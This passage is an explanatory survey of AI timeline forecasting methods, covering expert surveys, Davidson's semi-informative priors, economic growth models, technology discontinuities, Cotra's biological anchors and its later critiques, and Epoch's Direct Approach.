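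AI Impacts also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents who took their first degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so the lower response from Asia made the survey's forecast later. If half of the invitees were from Asia, correcting for this would make the forecast only about a year earlier.

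These checks cannot settle the question about frontier companies, because payments and reminders don't reach researchers who no longer publish. The "industry" category also groups frontier laboratories with all other companies. Given the divide that Field and colleagues found, the shortage of frontier researchers probably makes respondents' expectations somewhat more conservative overall. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

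### A forecast of other people's answers

Some of the spread in expert opinion is real disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the top quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize). The bottom quarter gave a 30% chance.

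The Institute had to reword its result about a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, which matched some claims by AI company leaders. On average, panelists expected 23% of the panel to later choose this scenario as the closest to what had happened. The Institute originally described this figure as the chance of the scenario itself, and a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats that reading.

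The two quantities can be far apart. Let *p* be the chance that rapid progress really happens, *a* the share of panelists who would choose the rapid scenario if it did, and *b* the share who would choose it even if it didn't. A panelist who reports the expected share should answer

share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If the panel always judged correctly (*a* = 100%, *b* = 0%), a share of 23% would mean a 23% chance of rapid progress. If 60% of panelists recognised rapid progress when it came, and none chose it wrongly, the same share would imply a 38% chance. If 80% recognised it but 15% chose it wrongly, it would imply a 12% chance.

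The Institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*. According to a comment on the latter, a writer who posts as titotal discussed the error with the Institute and published a full explanation. The correction doesn't change the panelists' answers, but nobody can convert the 23% into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how the panelists thought the panel would vote.

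## What do earlier technologies and economic history suggest?

Forecasts based on history avoid the wording problems of surveys. Forecasters have used the record of research projects to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. They have used economic growth and sudden advances in individual technologies to estimate how fast change will happen around that time.

### Seventy years without success

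In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, could reasonably believe about the date of AGI. Since then they have learned only how much effort has gone into AI research and that it has not yet produced AGI. By AGI, Davidson means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

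Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that could have succeeded but failed. The simplest way to learn from such a record is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then calculating the share of successes. After 64 failed years, up to 2020, this gives one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. Over the 16 years to 2036, the chance is about 20%.

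However, Laplace's rule starts from an absurdly high probability. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the unit of time. If each month counts as a trial, rather than each year, the chance within the first ten years is 99%.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the *first-trial probability*. If this is *p*, the imaginary record contains one success in 1/*p* trials. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is

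1 / (1/p + n).

Multiplying the chances of failure for the following *m* years, and subtracting the result from 1, gives

P(success within m years) = m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

By the end of 2026, *n* is 70. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
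|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI reduce a first-trial probability of 1/300 only to 1/370, because someone who thought the work would probably take centuries would not be very surprised that it is unfinished. A very low forecast must therefore come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would be extremely hard to build.

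### Choosing comparable cases

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability. In his view, the most relevant class is ambitious technologies that an established scientific field has explicitly tried to develop. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so his conservative estimate is only a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate, a 50% chance within 50 years, corresponds to about 1/50.

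Another reference class consists of developments that transformed work and society. Because AGI would be such a development, the probability that one occurs in a given year is an upper limit on the probability that AGI arrives that year. Davidson puts this limit at about 1/130 per year, assuming that history contains two such developments and that their likelihood in any year depends on how much technology advances that year.

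The best data come from mathematics, where AI Impacts found that an unsolved notable conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI, and considers this reference class the least informative.

His remaining class is a check on the method. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum version of Davidson's work, pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. If each of many such technologies had a good chance of arriving soon, the method would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive per decade. This suggests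 a first-trial probability below 1/100, although he puts very little weight on the exact number.

His central estimate is 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

AI research has grown unusually fast, and Davidson tries two ways to account for this. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He assumes that typical research grows 4.3% a year, as the effective number of US researchers did from 1930 to 2014, and that AI research grows 11% a year, based on counts of published papers. A year of AI research then contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year of typical research. The 64 years without success up to 2020 therefore count as about 160 years of typical research,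 and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. With the same first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%, compared with 4% when he counts calendar years.

In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Computation has grown much faster than the research workforce, because its price has fallen while spending has risen. Davidson assumed that the price would fall another hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that the largest training run by then would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. GPT-3, the largest in 2020, cost about $4.6 million. This version gives a central estimate of 15% by 2036, partly because he also drew on rough estimates of the computation behind human intelligence.

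Davidson sets the initial weights for his overall forecast by intuition, giving 30% to each way of counting trials and 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He then reduces the weight of the versions under which AGI was most likely to have arrived by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With less favourable inputs the 2036 figure falls to 1%, and with more favourable ones it rises to 18%.

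The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, four times Davidson's figure. The definitions differ, but a larger reason for the gap is probably that Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Systems have improved greatly since, so the same omission could now make the estimates too low. Davidson intended his estimates as a starting point, to be adjusted in light of other evidence.

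Assuming a constant chance per trial is also unrealistic, since it makes AGI more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later one. Davidson tested an alternative in which AGI requires several independent achievements. The annual chance starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held fixed, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The estimates stay close because Davidson made no assumption in this model about how many achievements remain.

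A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, raises the more basic objection that AI research has no identifiable "first trial" to which anyone could sensibly assign a probability, which they say makes the method useless. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient description. The same mathematics can describe a person's uncertainty about the total effort AGI requires, without assuming that researchers make separate attempts. This answers the objection to the trials, but forecasters must still use the reference classes to estimate how much effort AGI is likely to require.

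### Economic growth

Economic history is more useful for thinking about how fast machine intelligence will develop than about when it will arrive. The world economy now grows far faster than it did for most of history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that it doubled between 2000 and 2019, while early doublings must have taken millennia. *A note on historical economic growth* explains that this speedup could reflect continuous acceleration or a few separate shifts to faster kinds of growth.

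*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses rough estimates of world output over two million years to describe history as a series of *growth modes*, each with its own constant doubling time. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is moving towards doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode brought a similar acceleration, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

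Hanson thinks a new growth mode can grow for a long time inside the old economy before it affects total output. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. A fast-growing part of today's economy could therefore be the start of the next mode, although most such sectors slow once they reach the limits of the economy around them.

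Hanson's results depend on how he models the transitions. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, his preferred model puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. A simpler model gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. His prediction of how fast the economy would grow after the transition also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to a mailing list, he expected the next mode's doubling time to be between one month and four years. By May 2000 he was predicting weeks, and in a later version of the paper he wrote that the data "weakly" suggest days. All his forecasts depend on another transition being possible and resembling the few earlier ones. He accepts that the economy may instead be nearing fundamental limits.

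Roodman modelled the other possibility, continuous acceleration. He argues that growth accelerates because everyone can use the same idea at once, so a discovery can raise the whole economy's productivity. Suppose an economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so over the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. With every input tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36 units. Growth keeps accelerating, and in the continuous version of the model, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

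Roodman added random shocks to the model and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Starting from the 2019 economy, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Infinite output is physically impossible, but *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a 50% chance of something that is possible, world output growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

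Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. His model assumes, for example, that innovations spread instantly. When he added natural resources that growth can exhaust, the explosion became a collapse. Growth was also faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted from earlier data, and it has been slower than predicted since 1990. When he ran the model from 10,000 BC, the median date of the explosion was 1527. He concludes that accelerating growth makes the economy unstable, so output might one day rise or fall sharply. He considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

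Similar projections have a poor record. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated a trend in world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Roodman, they evidently chose the date as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In *Human wealth evolution* (2020), Sibani and Rasmussen fitted a model to eight centuries of output per person in Britain, France and Sweden, and it projected that output per person would become infinite in about 2020.

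Anyone who expects acceleration to resume must also explain why growth in output per person has been steady for 150 years in the most advanced economies. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes this partly to falling birth rates. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This cycle weakened when richer families began having fewer children. On this account, if machines could do people's work, including research, an economy could turn output directly into more workers and restart the cycle. The history does not show when such machines will exist.

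Even then, forecasts of explosive growth depend on a knife-edge assumption about returns to investment, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. Suppose people double the machines and other inputs they can accumulate. If output slightly more than doubles, growth accelerates without limit, but if it slightly less than doubles, growth eventually slows. Advocates of explosive growth therefore need evidence that returns would stay high enough as the economy expanded, and the long historical trend provides only indirect support for that.

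### Sudden jumps in technology

Individual technologies offer many more cases than the history of the world economy. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for times when a technology moved far ahead of its previous trend. It measured these jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

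AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Fifteen had a jump of at least a hundred years, and in 12 of those, or 32% of all the trends, the jump was also a clear break from a well-established trend. The first nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit of weight. The AI examples were smoother. Chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also had no such jump when AlexNet, an influential neural network, won a major competition in 2012, although only two earlier years of results were available for comparison.

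The 32% figure probably overstates how often technologies jump. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and many of the roughly ninety initial suggestions came from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). Many of the trends also cover centuries. On average, a trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, which implies about a 1% chance in any given decade.

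The number of jumps also depends on what the researchers measure and which curve they extend. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly in energy per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had 11 jumps of at least ten years' progress relative to linear or exponential trends, but none relative to one particular accelerating curve. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* warns that much of the underlying data is somewhat unreliable.

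For takeoff, a lasting change in the rate of progress may matter more than a single jump. From 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Flight speed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily but much faster than before is predicting this kind of change, which the 32% figure doesn't measure.

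### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other technologies that spread through the whole economy, and argue that its effects will unfold over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow, because organisations need time to change how they work and people are cautious about using AI where mistakes could be dangerous.

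Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised production around electric power. This is one reason for the delay of two to four decades that Sarma and colleagues describe.

The slow adoption of the electric motor is a strong argument against assuming that explosive economic growth will begin as soon as a capable machine arrives. It is much weaker evidence about when machines will be able to do all human work, because a technology can exist long before most firms use it. The comparison may also become less useful as AI improves. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor, but a firm might be able to give a sufficiently capable AI an existing employee's tasks with little reorganisation. Legal responsibility and safety testing would still slow adoption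 in fields such as medicine.

### Which past cases are comparable?

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing past cases the *reference class problem*. Estimates can vary widely even within a single class. For ambitious scientific projects, Davidson's lower limit for the first-trial probability is 1/3000, and his optimistic estimate is 1/50. After 70 failures, the chance of AGI within ten years would be 0.3% using the lower limit and 7.8% using the optimistic estimate.

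The starting date can matter just as much. Someone could start counting from about 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate work since then. If every year since then counts equally as a failure, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the estimate rises to 3.1%.

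The choice of class makes an even larger difference to forecasts of speed. Growth in the richest economies stayed steady during the period that produced the electric motor and the computer. If AI is comparable to them, it may have little visible effect on the growth rate, but if it is comparable to the rise of farming or industry, Hanson's method suggests that the economy would double within weeks. To choose between these comparisons, a forecaster has to judge whether AI will be able to replace human labour, which requires the details about AI that the outside view was supposed to set aside.

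Davidson responds by using several classes, giving the more relevant ones more weight, and treating each result as a rough limit. Several weak arguments may together rule out some extreme estimates, even though none can identify the right one. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Coefficient Giving's summary of Davidson's report, similarly argues that people who do not trust any detailed model of growth should still give some probability to another acceleration, because they know that growth has accelerated greatly over history.

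## How does a brain-based computing model produce a date?

The human brain is the only system known to do all human intellectual work, so some forecasters have used it to estimate how much computation a machine would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and projected when computers would match it. According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, both predicted the late 2020s.

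A computer as fast as the brain would still need software that makes it intelligent. Today's AI systems get their abilities through training, a long process of trial and error that adjusts a neural network until it performs well. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with human-level abilities, and when a developer could afford it.

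Ajeya Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, considers a single AI model that would be transformative if many copies of it were deployed. Its numbers are now out of date, but Davidson's takeoff model and several others use its method of estimating the compute needed for training.

### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra relied on Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, for an estimate of the brain's computing speed. One of his methods multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells (roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵), by how often a signal crosses each one (about once a second) and by the number of operations a computer would need to imitate the signal's effect. This method gave estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right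 software.

Cotra then considered several answers to the question of how much computation "trained" the brain. Her *lifetime anchor* counts what one brain does while growing up. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is only about ten times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. Allowing for machine learning being less efficient than the brain raised the estimate to about 10²⁷. Cotra still thought this was too low, because it implied a substantial chance that the computation used for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, would already have been enough for transformative AI. She chose a median of 10²⁸ and gave the anchor little weight.

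The *evolution anchor* counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm. Her total was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or a few thousand operations a second for each animal over half a billion to a billion years. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers the anchor very conservative because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection.

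Most of the weight goes to three *neural network anchors*. These assume a network about ten times the size of the brain and use the measured behaviour of existing networks to estimate how many examples it would have to learn from. The cost also depends on how much experience each example involves. Cotra calls this the *effective horizon length*, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. She measures it in subjective seconds. In one subjective second, a system processes as much material as a person does in a second, which for a reader is three or four words. The requirement is then

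training computation = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × horizon length.

Suppose the network performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and needs 10¹³ examples, a round number chosen for illustration. Training takes 10²⁹ FLOP if the network needs one subjective second to judge each example, and 10³⁵ FLOP if it needs a million seconds, or about 12 days.

Cotra's short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, her medium horizons from 17 minutes to 12 days, and her long horizons from 12 days to 32 years. She named the horizon as the model's largest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this part the most contentious. The reviewers disagreed about whether AI can learn hard tasks in small pieces. A system trained only to write a good next sentence can produce a whole essay by repeating that step. If research can be divided up in the same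 way, the short horizon is the right one. If a system can learn research only by trying whole projects and seeing the results, training will require thousands or millions of times more computation.

The *genome anchor* uses the brain's speed but sets the number of *parameters* (the adjustable values in a network) to the number of bytes in the human genome, somewhat under a billion. It treats training as a more efficient version of evolution. Feedback on a set of genes takes years to arrive, so this anchor assumes a long horizon.

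| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Lowest requirement after better algorithms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10²⁶ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 35%, shared with long horizon | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 35%, shared with short horizon | 10³⁴ |
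| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 10³⁶ |

The anchors' weights add up to 90%, and Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Each anchor is a wide distribution around its median, and the middle of the combined distribution is near the medium-horizon anchor.

### When the requirement becomes affordable

A developer can afford the training once

budget × FLOP per dollar ≥ requirement with 2020 methods ÷ gain from better algorithms since 2020.

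Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. At that price the medium-horizon requirement would have cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. She expected three trends to close the gap:

- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years or so, until it had fallen about a millionfold.
- After a rapid rise up to 2025, the largest training budget would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
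- Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, down to the limits in the table.

A simplified calculation shows how these trends produce a date. Suppose the largest budget in 2025 is $1 billion. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, it buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Five years of better algorithms have reduced the medium-horizon requirement to about 5 × 10³³ FLOP, which is about 13 million times what the budget buys. Closing that gap takes nearly 24 doublings. Cheaper hardware supplies 0.4 doublings a year, larger budgets 0.5 and better algorithms 0.5, for a total of 1.4, so the training becomes affordable after about 17 years, in 2042. The limit on algorithmic gains for this anchor adds about a year.

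Cotra's full model repeats the calculation for the whole range of possible requirements. It gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

These are only the dates by which someone could pay for the computation. Developers also need suitable data and a way to give the system an enormous number of attempts at the task, and regulation might delay them. Cotra therefore thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future. She thought they were too low for dates more than fifty years away, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build such a system by then.

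### Cotra's later forecasts

In 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She considered the change in the kind of system she was forecasting most important. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon develop systems that could do the rest. If people needed another ten years to build an AI scientist, automated researchers that made progress ten times faster could build it in one. Automating a single field should also require a smaller model and shorter horizons.

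She had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed. In the simplified calculation, that correction alone makes the date more than two years earlier.

Her answers in a later online exchange imply a 25% chance by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, of a milestone well short of transformative AI. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the world's leading expert in every field at a similar cost.

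Within two months she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she kept the 10% but wrote that she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out full automation that year, and she thought it much more likely within three to five years. By then she worked at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. She based her argument on how well AI performed long software tasks and did not use estimates of the brain.

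In autumn 2026 her colleagues at METR investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra's view that the company seemed already to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

### Yudkowsky's objections

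Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did and rejected her method. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, he argues mainly that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He compares the method to noting that a brain runs on about 20 watts and concluding that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

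If biology doesn't determine how much computing is required, the forecaster sets the amount by choosing an anchor. Kokotajlo's experience gives this objection some support. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, replacing each value with one he found more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

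Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought that if current methods needed until the 2050s, people would probably find something better before then.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that most of this criticism concerns assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how transformative AI will be developed and how her estimates of computation relate to an overall forecast. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* explains how he uses the model. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by brute-force training on long tasks, and that the model leaves out factors that are bound to matter, but he thinks it still limits which forecasts are reasonable. By 2060, he argues, developers should be able to afford almost any training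 run that Cotra considered necessary, and will have had about forty years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

This is a good defence of the later rows, because they require only that computation becomes very plentiful, whichever anchor is right. But it leaves most of the case for a median of 2050, the number people remembered, unsupported. The 50% ceiling for 2036 is also weaker than it looks, because one of Karnofsky's reasons for it was that training on long-horizon tasks would still be unaffordable by then, which depends on how fast computation and algorithms improve.

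The growth rate also determines how much the choice of anchor changes the forecast date. The lifetime and evolution medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart. At the 1.4 doublings a year used in the simplified calculation, effective compute would take 31 years to grow from one to the other. At about tenfold a year, the same growth would take 13 years.

### What happened to the growth rates

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025 and its projections for the next few years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports his results. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Each year, the computation used for training grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms made each unit of it three times as effective.

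Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and hardware prices, although they did not allow for training runs becoming longer. They were much further off on algorithms, where they expected a gain of about 30% a year and the actual gain was 200%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. The best needed 44 times less than AlexNet, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

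Cotra assumed slower progress than the 16-month figure implied because researchers can directly optimise performance on a narrow, well-defined task, but they could not yet do this for a transformative model because nobody had trained one. Without her adjustment, the figure would have given a gain of about 68% a year, still far below 200%, so most of the error came from the evidence she used. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy, so it was a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

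In the simplified calculation, growth of 10.7-fold a year from 2025 closes the medium-horizon gap in about 7 years instead of 17, which moves the date from 2042 to 2032. A single training run would then need about 7,000 times as much computation as in 2025, and developers may not be able to pay for that. Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

Epoch's rates also allow a rough check on the anchors. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from the 10²³ FLOP used for GPT-3 in 2020, it passed the lifetime anchor's median in 2025, but no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed. It would be a little over 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026, nearly two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor. Astral Codex Ten considers that anchor ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But Cotra's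 horizon concerns the feedback a system needs during training, not the length of the tasks it can do. Systems trained mostly on short steps have learned to do work that takes people hours, which makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but so far not for the reason he emphasised. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new approach had made the measurements useless as of February 2026, and progress still came mainly from more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. The blogger nostalgebraist came closer to the actual fault when he argued that the detailed model depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and noted in passing that little evidence supported the algorithmic forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident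 because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. Cotra's distribution covered thirteen orders of magnitude of possible computing requirements, yet it gave arrival by 2030 less than a 10% chance.

The model's starting point may also be wrong. Cotra judged machine learning to be about two and a half orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, points out that she based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These have little to do with the state of algorithms in 2020 and would have suggested much the same penalty in 2000 or 2040. Yet the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020. Because the computing requirement halves every two years, moving the baseline 20 years earlier or later changes the requirement about a thousandfold,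 which moves the date by about seven years at Cotra's growth rates.

### A requirement without the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, estimates the training requirement without using the brain. It relies on *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's predictions of text improve with more training computation. Even a perfect predictor would make mistakes, because human writing is partly unpredictable. A real model does worse than a perfect one, but the gap shrinks with more training.

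Barnett and Besiroglu use this margin to calculate how much of a model's writing an ideal judge would have to read before telling it apart from a person's. On average, each word gives the judge an amount of evidence equal to the margin, so

words needed = evidence required ÷ margin per word.

If the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the evidence required is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. With a margin of 0.01 per word, the judge needs about 460 words. Halving the margin doubles this to 920.

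They argue that if a model's writing is indistinguishable from a scientist's over the length of a whole research paper, the model could do the scientist's part in producing such papers. A forecaster chooses a length, uses the scaling law to find how much training would make the model's writing indistinguishable over that length, and then projects when that training will be affordable, as in Cotra's model. They treat the result as an upper limit, because a system could do useful research without imitating human writing so closely.

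The computation required depends heavily on the chosen length. Under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.15, so making the indistinguishable text ten times longer takes a few million times more computation. The forecaster no longer has to choose a biological anchor, but choosing a long paper over a short report can raise the requirement by more than six orders of magnitude.

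The step from writing to research is also doubtful. A biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and failed experiments behind it, so a model might learn to write convincing papers without being able to do the research. The upper limit may also be too high to be useful. Since about 2024, developers have improved AI systems by letting them reason for longer before they answer, and a scaling law for predicting text does not measure that gain.

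## Why spread an estimate over many powers of ten?

Cotra's model and the Direct Approach both leave the computing requirement uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Forecasters this uncertain about an input can get a badly misleading answer if they use a single best guess.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) give an example from astronomy in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which asks why nobody has found signs of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. They imagine nine factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with all values equally likely. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the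 nine factors at random many times, about 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. A few low factors are enough to make the product tiny, and a calculation with midpoints ignores that possibility.

### A bell curve for powers of ten

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that human-level AI needs 10³³ FLOP of training, but the true figure could easily be a thousand times higher or lower. An ordinary bell curve can't describe this belief, because a curve wide enough to make 10³⁶ plausible would put nearly half its probability on negative amounts of computation.

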